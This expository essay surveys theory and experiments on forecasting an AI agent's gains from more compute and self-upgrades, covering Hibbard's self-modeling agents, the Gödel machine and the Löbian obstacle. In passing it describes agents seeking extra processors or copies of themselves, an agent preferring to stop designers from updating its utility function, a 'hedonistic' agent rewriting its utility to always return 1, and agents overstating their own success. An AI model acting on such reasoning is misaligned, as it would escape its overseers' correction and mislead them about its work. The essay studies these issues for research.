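# Predicting how an AI agent's utility grows with its computing power and other resources

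## What has to be predicted, and why the agent cannot simply compute it

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment based on what it observes. Every agent runs on limited hardware, but many could get more by renting processors, asking their operators for a larger budget, or starting further copies of themselves. Deciding whether that is worthwhile requires a forecast of how much better the agent would do with the extra resources. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posed this problem for self-improving agents in 2014. It has since become a practical problem too, because agents built on large language models (programs trained on text) cost money at every step.

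Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this with a simple example, which Hibbard (2015) quoted in an email that February. Suppose that an agent's average score has risen significantly every time it moved to better hardware. Its model of the world is far too small to simulate the real world, which contains the agent. The model might still predict, with some probability, that the score will rise again after the next purchase. It only has to pick up one regularity in a list of past scores, without working out what the larger agent will think.

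### Actions, histories and value

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) defines the terms needed to state the problem exactly. At each time step, the agent sends an action *a* to the environment and receives an observation *o*. The history *h* is the record of all actions and observations so far. The agent has an environment model, a learned program that gives the probability ρ(o | ha) of observing *o* if the agent takes action *a* after history *h*. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) gives a very small example, a program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. This program gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The agent keeps the candidate program that best combines a high probability for the actual history with a short length.

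Utility, written u(h), is a number between 0 and 1 that says how good a history is by the agent's own standard. Any preferences that rank every pair of outcomes and never run in a circle can take this form. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less, much as a dollar of profit next year is worth less than a dollar today. Value is the expected sum of present and future utility after discounting, and two equations define it by turns:

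v(h) = u(h) + γ max v(ha), where the maximum runs over the possible actions *a*

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(hao), where the sum runs over the possible observations *o*

An agent that sorts parcels has two steps left and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Its utility in each step is the share of parcels that reach the right bin. Its scanner is badly aligned, so it gets a utility of 0.3 per step. It can instead spend the first step calibrating the scanner, which yields no utility in that step and succeeds with probability 0.8. If calibration succeeds, the agent will sort every parcel correctly in the second step. Sorting in both steps is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57. Calibrating first is worth 0.8 × (0.9 × 1.0) + 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.774, so the agent calibrates.

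A resource is anything limited that the agent uses to choose and act, such as processors, memory, time, data, money, tools or copies of itself. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) formally models these limits as separate capacities for observing, acting and computing, and allows the agent to change them. An upgrade is an action that gives the agent more resources or a better program.

### The obstacle

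To carry out the recursion in full, an agent must go through every history that could follow the present one. With ten possible actions, ten possible observations and ten steps to go, there are 10²⁰ such histories. Finding the best environment model also takes resources that grow exponentially with the length of the history, according to Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014). A real agent therefore approximates both. More computing power allows closer approximations and better choices, so an agent that maximizes utility has a reason to seek it.

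The benefit of more resources is hard to quantify because it comes from the better choices the larger agent would make, and the present agent would have to do the larger agent's computing to know those choices. Hibbard argues that an agent cannot use its limited resources to find out what it would compute with greater ones, and that the environment keeps changing while it tries. An agent whose successor would run ten times faster needs at least ten seconds to reproduce one second of the successor's work. It can take that time if nothing urgent is happening, so the argument is strongest where the agent must act in real time. But a successor with more memory may not fit into the present machine at all.

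The recursion also cannot represent the benefit of more computing power. It could handle the scanner because the environment model could predict what a calibrated scanner does. Suppose the parcel agent instead considers installing a second processor, which would take one step away from sorting. Every later branch of the calculation still uses the present model and the present list of actions, so installation is valued at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, against 0.57 for sorting, however good the processor is. Hibbard's book makes the general point that this kind of forward-looking calculation cannot express a more accurate model, or a wider range of actions and observations, as the result of the next action. He had already outlined a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which was to include a model of the agent's own implementation in the environment model.

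However, an exact copy of the agent will not fit inside its model. A commenter on the forum post *World-models containing self-models* considered an agent that runs every *l*-bit hypothesis about the world for *t* steps. The agent needs 2ˡ × *t* steps in total, but each hypothesis has only *t* steps in which to reason about the agent. At 30 bits, the shortfall is a factor of about a billion. According to the post, a computable agent can still learn a model of itself along with the rest of the world. The commenter objected that a model that learns to predict some property directly, ignoring the agent, will miss whatever depends on the agent's source code. This disagreement matters a good deal for upgrades. An agent that has bought three processors of one kind can use the learned relation to predict the effect of a fourth, but it has no precedent for a rewritten planning program.

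Becoming larger does not solve the agent's problem. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent inside its environment is smaller than that environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat the agent as a finite program running inside a universal computer. In that setting, the environment has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is. So after each upgrade, the agent still cannot calculate exactly what the next one would do. The wider task of reasoning about an agent much more intelligent than the reasoner is called Vingean reflection. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a technical report on it by Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

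Even a perfect predictor could not give a correct fixed answer to every question. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that asks an oracle (an imaginary device that answers questions about programs) whether the machine's own chance of printing 1 exceeds one half, and then prints the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle can be consistent only by tossing a fair coin. Such oracles exist as mathematical objects, but the commenter on the forum post saw no obvious counterpart for machines with limited computing power.

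### The quantity wanted

What the agent or its owner needs is a difference:

gain = expected value with the upgrade − expected value without it − cost

Only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody can measure the gain from a single run. The cost must be in the same unit as value, and if the utility function already includes the money or time spent, subtracting it again would count it twice. The agent has to predict the size of the gain as well as its direction, because it needs an amount from which to subtract the cost. Earlier experiments on whether language models can predict research results mostly asked them to pick the better of two ideas. The models did this more often than chance, but their choices didn't show how much better one idea was. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) therefore asks five models to predict the score that each of 288 ideas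 will reach.

A small forecasting error can turn an expected gain into a loss, because the gain is often a small difference between large numbers. Suppose the value is 3.0 without an upgrade and 3.6 with it, and the upgrade costs 0.4, so the gain is 0.2. If the forecast of 3.6 was ten per cent too high, the true figure is about 3.27 and the upgrade loses about 0.13. The cost is also uncertain. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding agents, when asked before a task, systematically underestimate how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) they will use.

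A different formula applies when the agent can keep its old result. *GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that make repeated attempts at a task and hand in the best one. It defines the expected gain from continuing as E[max(Y − r, 0) | h], where *Y* is the score the attempt could still reach and *r* is the score already in hand. Suppose *r* is 0.5, and continuing leads to 0.9 with probability 0.25 and to 0.4 otherwise. The plain difference in expected score is only 0.025, but the formula gives a gain of 0.1, because the agent keeps its 0.5 if the new result is worse. An upgrade that the agent can undo resembles this case. If the upgrade overwrites the old program, the plain difference is the right measure.

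### Who makes the prediction

The agent itself has its own history and whatever it can tell about its internal state, but it has seen only one course of events and cannot repeat the same week with twice the memory. Experiments on how well current systems use this information are not encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered language models nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that the model could fulfil half of them. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept about half, and its profits rose; GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned about nothing. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, so the estimates were at fault. Newer models show the same optimistic bias on a related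 question. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five of them in mid-task how much more budget they would need, in tokens or in money, time and warehouse space. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all twenty pairings of model and environment. An agent with this bias will ask for too little at the start and then keep using resources on tasks it is unlikely to finish.

The developer can run copies of one agent from the same starting point under many budgets and compare the results, which gives it better evidence than a history would. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) does this with four agent systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The developer also has the training records. It knows less about the tasks the agent will meet in use, and a curve measured on test problems may not hold for them.

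An outside overseer, such as an auditor or a monitoring program, usually sees only behavior and whatever the developer discloses, though it may see the behavior of many agents. That can be enough for a useful forecast. Zhao and colleagues' predictor averages the outputs of many small decision trees, runs on a single processor thread, and uses only the visible history. They trained it on complete recorded attempts so that it could compare each halfway point with what came after. In replays of recorded runs from three test environments, it generally let agents reach the same quality with fewer tokens than the comparison methods did. This is close to Fallenstein's point, since the predictor is tiny compared with the language model whose progress it forecasts. But each combination of agent and environment needed its own trained predictor, and there are no records to train one on for an upgraded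 agent that has never run.

An independent prediction is also useful to an overseer when the agent would benefit from its own forecast. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one model, after finishing its tasks, estimated its success rate at 77% when the true rate was 22%. The paper cites such evidence to argue against relying naively on agents' self-assessments.

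### Which resource, and which score

"More computing power" can mean more training compute, which is used to make an agent before it is put to use, or more run-time compute, which the agent uses while working on a task. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates the two by writing expected performance as P(s, b, D, E), where *s* is the state of the agent, *b* its budget during use, *D* the range of tasks and *E* the outside support it receives. Training changes *s*, while extra thinking time changes *b* but not *s*. The resources needed to find and test a better *s* come from a separate improvement budget. Fallenstein's new hardware raises *b*, though it may also change *s* if the agent uses the spare capacity to learn.

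A gain from increasing one of these is weak evidence of what increasing the other would do, and returns can run out even within one of them. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents tasked with improving another language model by training it further. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. On the much harder AIME 2025 competition problems, roughly 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which is within the noise. An agent that extrapolated from the early gains on GSM8K would have greatly overestimated the benefit of more tokens.

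The score in Fallenstein's illustration needs the same care, because a benchmark score is only a proxy for utility. Elo ratings, which come from chess, show how the two can differ. A lead of 400 points over an opponent means an expected score of about 0.91 per game, and a lead of 800 means about 0.99. For an agent that cares about winning against that opponent, the first 400 points above equality add about 0.41 to the expected score and the next 400 add only about 0.08, although the two steps look equal on a chart of ratings. Hibbard adds a difficulty that no change of scale removes. The utility that the agent computes only approximates what its designers intended, so a correct forecast of the computed utility may be a poor forecast of the intended one.

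## Judging an upgrade by forward calculation or by proof

An agent that has never bought a processor or rewritten its planning program has no record of how such changes turn out. It can still try to judge an upgrade, either by using its environment model to calculate the consequences forward or by proving from axioms that the upgraded agent would do better. Most exact results in this area concern agents that already have all the computing power they need, or changes that don't affect the hardware.

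### Forward calculation

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. Hibbard's book extends the recursion for value so that an agent can also choose its own successor. After a history *h*, the policy π returns an action *a′* and the policy π′ that the agent will follow from then on. The value of following π is then

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′), where ⟨a′, π′⟩ = π(h)

v(π, ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao), where the sum runs over the possible observations *o*

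The optimal agent, π*, always picks the action and policy that together have the highest value. Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 is that this agent never chooses to modify itself, provided that the environment can affect the agent only through observations, the agent has enough resources to carry out the calculation, and it changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history *h* the agent prefers action *a′* with a different policy π′ to every action with π*. Then v(π′, ha′) is greater than v(π*, ha′). Both are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities, so at least one observation must lead to a history *h′* at which π′ is worth more than π*. The utility u(h′) is the same under both policies, so π′ must choose something better at *h′* than π* does. But π* chooses the best available pair of action and policy at every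 history, so this is impossible.

The condition about resources excludes the case in which an upgrade would help. An agent that can complete the whole calculation already makes the best choices its model allows, so a faster processor would bring it no gain and would still cost something. In the parcel example, forward calculation gave a value of 0.27 for installing a second processor and 0.57 for sorting. Those figures would be correct for an agent with adequate resources. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, because they stand outside their environment and have to be larger than it, whereas an agent considering renting processors is inside its environment and smaller than it.

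Forward calculation also misjudges the value of a better environment model. Suppose the parcel agent's model gives calibration a 0.8 chance of success, but the true chance is 0.1. Calibrating first is then worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.333. An accurate model would lead the agent to sort instead, for 0.57, a gain of about 0.24. But the present model values calibrating at 0.774, so the agent calculates that the upgrade would lose about 0.20. The agent is using the faulty model to estimate the value of replacing it. Hibbard's solution is to make model improvement a fixed part of the agent's design, based on the history so far, instead of an action that the agent chooses.

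Forward calculation is better suited to changes whose effects the present model can already describe. Hibbard includes changes to the utility function and the discount in this group. The result still depends on how the agent defines the value of a future in which it has changed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three definitions. In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

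A "hedonistic" agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It types the command because every later step then gets the maximum utility of 1. With γ = 0.9, its calculated value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself. The command doesn't change its calculated value, so it may or may not type it, and it could just as easily damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the modified agent would do. It doesn't type the command, because it predicts that the modified agent would have no reason to win at chess.

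Everitt and colleagues prove that, however a realistic agent breaks ties, every policy it switches to will remain optimal by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. Hibbard's proposition offers less protection because it shows only that some optimal agent never modifies itself and, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it also holds for ignorant agents.

The stronger theorem still assumes an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that the guarantee fails for agents that choose slightly worse actions, whose goals can then drift as they modify themselves. The theorem also doesn't help to value speed. Everitt and colleagues mention faster computation as an example of a beneficial self-modification, but a policy in their model is only a mapping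 from histories to actions, so two programs that compute the same mapping have the same value even if one takes a second and the other a year.

### An agent that its environment computes

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a framework in 2012 that has room for any upgrade. They called it space-time embedded intelligence. The agent is a program that the environment runs, and at every time step the environment may produce a different program and different hardware to run it on. Actions and observations disappear as separate things, and the history becomes a sequence of agents. If *h* is the sequence so far and π is the next agent, the value is

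v(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) [γ u(hπ) + v(hπ)], where the sum runs over all possible next agents and γ is the discount for the next step

The best first agent is the highest-value program short enough for the initial hardware. In this framework, renting a processor is an event like any other, since it makes a larger agent more likely to come next in the sequence.

Calculating a number from the formula, however, requires ρ, the probability of every possible next agent after every possible sequence. Orseau and Ring admitted that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Hibbard explains that the framework includes no method for learning ρ from observations because it makes no assumption about how the agent observes its environment. So the value of a second processor is well defined, but nobody can compute it from the framework alone.

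### The Gödel machine

A proof can show that one quantity is larger than another without anyone computing either exactly. For example, a programmer can prove, without running either search, that finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes at most 20 comparisons if each comparison halves the remaining list, and up to a million if the search starts at the top and checks every name in order.

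Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, applied this idea to self-improvement in 2003 with a design called the Gödel machine. One part of its program interacts with the environment in whatever way the designer chose. The other part searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it would bring more utility than continuing to search. Utility here means the expected sum of rewards up to some final time. The machine switches when it finds such a proof. The new program can differ from the old one in any respect, including how it searches for proofs.

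*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates Schmidhuber's main theorem that every such switch is globally optimal, meaning that switching now has a higher utility than letting the search continue and produce any other program later. This follows because the machine has to prove that switching is better than searching on. The option of searching on includes all the rewrites that the search might still find, so a program that beats this option also beats waiting for a better one.

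The theorem applies only to rewrites for which the machine finds a proof, and it doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any proofs or find them in time to be useful. The proofs also depend on axioms about the environment. Hibbard argues that an agent has to assume prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its own memory, and that its proofs about the environment are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations. He also notes that Schmidhuber's model leaves out possible increases in the computer's resources. A Gödel machine could adopt a faster planning program for its present hardware, but it would need an extended model to decide whether to buy more hardware.

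A proof that one program is better than another also doesn't show how much better it is. The machine doesn't need to know, because its utility can include the resources used in switching, but an owner comparing upgrades with different prices does.

### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares study a simplified agent of this kind in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent has a safe default action for every observation. A second component, which the agent doesn't fully trust, may suggest a different action, with a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. It needs only a mathematical definition of expected utility and never has to compute it, so the missing numbers in Orseau and Ring's framework are less of a problem.

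The difficulty begins when the suggested action is to create a successor that works in the same way. Suppose the parcel agent is considering moving its program, unchanged, to a faster computer. The copy will act on whatever it proves, so the agent has to show that whatever the copy proves is true. The copy uses the same axioms as the agent, so the agent would have to prove that its own axioms never lead to a falsehood such as 0 = 1. A consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem), so the agent cannot justify the move, even though it is obviously safe.

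This is called the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem, which states that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. An agent that assumed all its own proofs were correct could therefore prove anything, including that a terrible action is the best one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, explains that they were studying agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles.

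The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. If we take the usual axioms of set theory and add the assumption that everything provable from them is true, we get a stronger system. Repeating this step on each new system until there are seven gives a series of increasing strength. An agent that uses the seventh system can rely on a successor that uses the sixth, and so on down to the original axioms. After seven rewrites, the agent can't justify another rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory.

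### The procrastination paradox

Letting the agent trust its successor's reasoning leads to a different problem. Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed later. Since the goal is met either way, the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

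An agent that uses only the usual axioms of set theory cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects such an agent from the paradox, and that any solution to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. The paradox also appeared in a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to get around the obstacle. Upgrades can easily create the same situation. An agent that can always buy another processor before it starts work could justify each purchase by the work its next version will do, and never begin.

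A more promising partial solution uses an infinite series of axiom systems that Fallenstein had constructed earlier. Each system can prove the next one sound, but only for statements that a program can check for any given stretch of time, such as "the agent does no serious damage in its first thousand steps". Claims about discounted utility can take this form, because discounting limits how much the distant future can matter. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps can add at most about 0.05 to a total that cannot exceed 10. If its utilities are also computable, an agent that uses this series can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

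Fallenstein and Soares could not transfer this solution to the Gödel machine, which has to prove that switching is strictly better than staying as it is. The machine cannot rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent, and with inconsistent axioms it might accept any program, including, by luck, the best one. So it can't prove that any particular rewrite is better than staying as it is. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which concerns only the switches the machine makes.

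### Hibbard's reply: a finite universe

Gödel's and Löb's theorems concern systems that can express statements about infinitely many numbers. Hibbard (2014) argues that agents don't need such systems, because the universe can hold no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. With a finite number of possible states, an agent can replace "for every *x*" with a list of all the cases and check each one. For example, in arithmetic with only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, where 1 + 2 = 0, an agent can try all nine pairs and find that every number has a partner that brings the sum to 0. A program can in principle decide whether any statement about a finite domain is true. Hibbard also points out that the statement "these axioms are consistent" refers to infinitely many possible proofs, so a theory of a finite domain cannot express it.

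But a question that a program can answer in principle may still take far more resources than any real agent has. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. By Hibbard's figures, the universe can hold only about 10⁹⁰ bits if gravity is ignored, so no agent could store one bit for each state. Equations and general arguments can sometimes replace a list of cases, and Hibbard's book relies on this. Hibbard also concedes that an agent may lack the resources for the full procedure and have to search for ordinary proofs, which it may fail to find. Löb's theorem remains relevant when resources are limited, since a version of it applies to reasoners with bounded memory and speed.

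Hibbard's reply therefore removes a theoretical objection but gives the agent no way to estimate what an upgrade is worth. He suggests that inaccurate environment models and limits on memory and speed are more serious problems than the logical ones. He proposes that the agent learn to predict the value of upgrades from its history, rather than rely on exhaustive calculation or proof.

### Testing candidates for a limited time

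A practical way to make the problem finite is to test each proposed rewrite for a limited time. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that without a time limit, no program that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs a candidate that runs the checking program on itself, then performs badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong in both cases. Letting the checker make random choices does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. However, the result rules out only a perfect checker. A cautious one could still accept many real improvements, though it would have to miss others.

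With a time limit and a finite list of candidates, the agent can run them all and find an improvement whenever the list contains one. However, "improvement" here means a higher score on the limited test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. The agent must also be able to run each candidate, so it can compare two planning programs on its current machine but cannot test a program that only fits on a machine it has not yet bought.

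In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement of proof. Their system accepts a rewrite if there is enough statistical evidence that the rewrite improves a specified score, and it limits the risk of wrong decisions over the whole series of rewrites. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a formal proof. The prediction therefore depends on measurements of the candidate rewrite rather than on deduction from what the agent already knew.

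### What an agent can gain without outside resources

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* examines which new problems an agent could solve by rewriting itself. Let *A* be the source of information that the agent can consult, such as a database. C(A) is the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program with access to *A* can answer correctly for every input. An agent may rewrite its problem-solving program, its tests and the program that produces the rewrites. If it can make all these changes using only *A*, every problem it learns to solve was already in C(A), because a single program with access to *A* could simulate the whole rewriting process.

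Access to an outside source, such as a teacher or a laboratory, may enlarge the class. A fixed file of the source's answers can be useful but cannot enlarge the class, because a program could have contained the same file from the start.

This result sets no limit on how much utility an agent can gain. C(A) includes every problem that a program can solve given enough time and memory, so adding a second processor does not change it. The paper gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers to a table. It can answer more and more questions quickly, although it could have worked out each answer slowly from the start. The paper states that the theory leaves open how fast practical abilities can grow.

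Its experiments show how much performance can vary within one class. A learner had to discover a hidden rule by asking a teacher 12 questions, which a separate program chose. The researchers measured the share of inputs for which the answer was already certain, averaged over the stages of learning. When different inputs became common, this share was about 9% with a fixed question-choosing program and about 50% with one that had kept revising itself. A simple method that always chose the most informative question for the current sample reached 53%, using roughly a tenth of the computing time that revision took. All three needed all 12 questions to learn the rule completely, and the class of solvable problems stayed the same.

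## Learning the value of upgrades from the agent's own history

A self-modeling agent calculates how much utility followed each of its past actions and looks for a short program that explains the results. It uses this program to predict the value of its possible next actions, including upgrades. Hibbard introduced the design in 2014.

### From past utility to a predicted value

The first step is to compute the observed value of every past action, which is the discounted utility that followed it. For the action at step *i*, when the history has reached step *t*,

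ov(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γ u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱ u(hₜ)] / (1 − γⁿ), where n = t − i + 1 is the number of steps on record

The division corrects for short records. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets a utility of 0.4 at every step. The discounted sum is 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76 over two steps and approaches 4 over a very long time. Dividing 0.76 by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 also gives 4, so the agent can compare a recent action with one from long ago. A constant utility of 0.6 gives 6, and the highest possible value is 10. The agent rounds each result to a number from a finite list so that a program can assign a probability to each number.

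The agent then adds the observed values to its history, next to the observations from the same steps. It searches for the program *q* that maximizes P(h′ | q) × 2^(−|q|), where h′ is the enlarged history, P(h′ | q) is the probability *q* assigns to h′, and |q| is the length of *q* in bits. The agent already used this rule to find its environment model, but now the program must also account for the agent's own results.

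Each extra bit of length halves a program's score, so a longer program has to fit the record better to score as high. Suppose the parcel agent has 20 observed values, ten of about 4 from long before it got a second processor and ten of about 6 from afterwards. A program that gives 4 and 6 equal chances, with or without the second processor, assigns this record a probability of about one in a million. A program that gives 4 a probability of 0.9 without the second processor, and 6 a probability of 0.9 with it, assigns the record 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. That is about 127,000 times higher, so the second program scores higher if it is at most 16 bits longer. With only two values from each period, its probability would be about ten times higher, and it could be at most 3 bits longer.

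Finally, the agent predicts the value of each possible next action:

v(ha) = Σ r × ρ(ov = r | h′a), where the sum runs over the possible observed values *r*

If the program predicts that buying a third processor has a 0.7 chance of yielding an observed value of 8 and a 0.3 chance of yielding 5, the predicted value of buying it is 7.1. Continuing to sort is worth 6, so the agent buys the processor. The expected gain is 1.1 if the agent's utility function already counts the price.

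Unlike forward calculation, this method looks only one action ahead and assumes nothing about what program will run after the upgrade. Hibbard gives an example of a relation an agent could learn this way, a published curve linking a chess program's rating to its search depth.

The method also accounts for damage to the agent. *World-models containing self-models* describes an action that brings a fairly large reward but leaves the agent unable to act for the rest of the episode. A model that learns only how each action changes the world does not link this action to the idle steps that follow, so a planner using the model will keep planning as if the agent could choose freely afterwards. The post proposes adding a second model that predicts each state from the one before and so implicitly covers the agent's own choices. In a record of observed values, the idle steps directly lower the estimated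 value of the action that caused them.

### Upgrades that pay late

Suppose that an upgrade yields no utility for three steps, while the agent installs and tests it, and 0.7 per step from then on. Without it, the agent would get 0.4 at every step, for an observed value of 4. Once at least three steps are on record, the observed value of the upgrade is

7 × (0.729 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9ⁿ), where 0.729 = 0.9³

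The table compares this upgrade with an action that yields 0.9 once and then leaves the agent idle.

| Steps on record | Carrying on as before | Upgrade that pays late | Action that disables the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.37 | 2.20 |
| 9 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.09 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 1.02 |
| No limit | 4.00 | 5.10 | 0.90 |

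Until ten steps are on record, the upgrade looks worse than carrying on, although it is worth over a quarter more in the long run. The disabling action looks excellent at first, but its estimated value falls below 4 at the third step. Dividing by 1 − γⁿ assumes that the rest of the future will be as good, on average, as the recorded part. The resulting estimate is correct for constant utility, too low for an upgrade whose benefits come late, and too high for an action whose benefits come early.

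A slightly longer delay before an upgrade pays off can make the agent wait much longer to see that it was worthwhile. If the upgrade yields nothing for five steps instead of three, its long-run value is 7 × 0.9⁵ = 4.13, which is still better than carrying on, but its observed value doesn't pass 4 until 30 steps are on record. An agent that can undo its upgrades might remove a good one before then. Its program can learn that recent upgrades look worse than they are if it has several older ones on record, but not from a single upgrade.

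### The utility function and the later versions

Because designers cannot list in advance everything a complex agent will meet, Hibbard has them define utility as a procedure the agent applies to its learned model of the environment. In the self-modeling design this seems circular, because the observed values depend on the utility function, the utility function depends on the learned program, and the program depends on the observed values. The 2014 paper solves this by taking the utility function from an earlier program. At step 50, for example, the agent can calculate its observed values with the utility function from step 49 and then search for a new program, which supplies the utility function for step 51.

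Hibbard's 2015 paper *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* gives the observed value a time index, because every new step changes the observed values of all earlier actions. It also notes that the agent can learn from others. One program explains both the observations and the values, and shorter programs are preferred, so the agent will favor a rule that covers both its own improvements and those of other agents. If another robot in the depot sorted faster after getting a new processor, that would support the parcel agent's forecast for its own purchase. The paper also bases utility on human values and adds conditions against altering those values.

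Hibbard's email reply to Fallenstein, *self modeling and motivated value selection* (2015), describes another use of the learned function. An agent that maximizes its present utility function has a reason to prevent its designers from updating that function as the agent learns more about people. Hibbard's agent learns from a history in which such updates have already happened, so the function it learns can include them.

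Hibbard's book, also from 2015, divides the learned program into an environment model and a value model, because a rival with more computing power may be able to predict what the agent does. Hibbard ran software experiments with matching pennies, a game in which two players each lay down a coin and one wins if the coins match, while the other wins if they differ. The players used lookup tables to learn each other's habits, and a player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the table space and the other never recovered. In a contest like this, the value of extra memory depends on how much the opponent has. But a player that chooses heads or tails at random will win half its games on average against any opponent.

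Hibbard therefore gives the agent an extra action that picks one of the ordinary actions at random. In simplified form, the agent draws a possible value for each ordinary action and takes the action with the highest draw. Each value's chance of being drawn is proportional to its probability times the value itself. Suppose sorting is worth 4 for certain, while scanning is worth 6 or 2 with equal probability. The agent draws 6 for scanning with probability 0.75, which is higher than sorting's 4, so it scans three times out of four.

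The environment receives the action but not the fact that the agent chose it at random. The value model has to learn the value of choosing at random, so its input should be the fact that the choice was random, not the resulting action. The book therefore uses two models. This also removes the circularity, because the environment model now uses only actions and observations. But a rule covering both the agent's own upgrades and those of others no longer saves length, since each model needs its own copy.

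The book's first value model uses only past actions and values. Hibbard compares this to learning a video game from the score without seeing the screen. In the second version, the environment model predicts the next observation, and the value model then predicts the value from the action and that observation. The book also allows the lists of possible actions and observations to grow, with a rule that translates old entries into the new list. For example, after the parcel agent gets a second arm, the old entry "move arm left" can become "move first arm left".

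### Forcing upgrades on the agent

An agent that has never upgraded has no observed values for upgrades, and if its first one pays late, it may avoid the next. Hibbard's book deals with this by dividing the agent's life into three stages:

1. An agent that doesn't act learns an environment model. Safe substitute agents choose the actions, and the designers can wait until the estimated errors of the model fall below a threshold.
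2. The self-modeling agent takes over, but the designers force various upgrades on it so that it can learn how they affect value. They also force it to experience damage, protect itself and choose at random.
3. The agent chooses all its own actions, including upgrades.

The second stage is similar to an experiment. If the designers choose at random when to upgrade the agent, the upgrades won't systematically coincide with busy weeks or easy tasks, as the agent's own purchases might.

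Each trial takes time, however. With γ = 0.9, the first 29 steps after an action carry 95% of the weight in its value, so testing ten upgrades separately takes about 290 steps. With γ = 0.99, one upgrade takes 299 steps and ten take almost 3,000. The designers also have to undo each upgrade before the next trial, or the observed value of the first will include the benefits of the second. And the agent learns only about the kinds and sizes of upgrade that the designers can provide.

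### What the observed values can show

Forced upgrades don't remove every difficulty, because an action's observed value includes everything that happened after it. Suppose that the parcel agent gets a utility of 0.4 per step until it buys a processor and 0.6 from then on. With a long record, the purchase has an observed value of 6. Sorting a parcel one step earlier has an observed value of 0.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.8, and sorting one ten steps earlier has about 4.7. The program has to infer that these values rise because the purchase is approaching.

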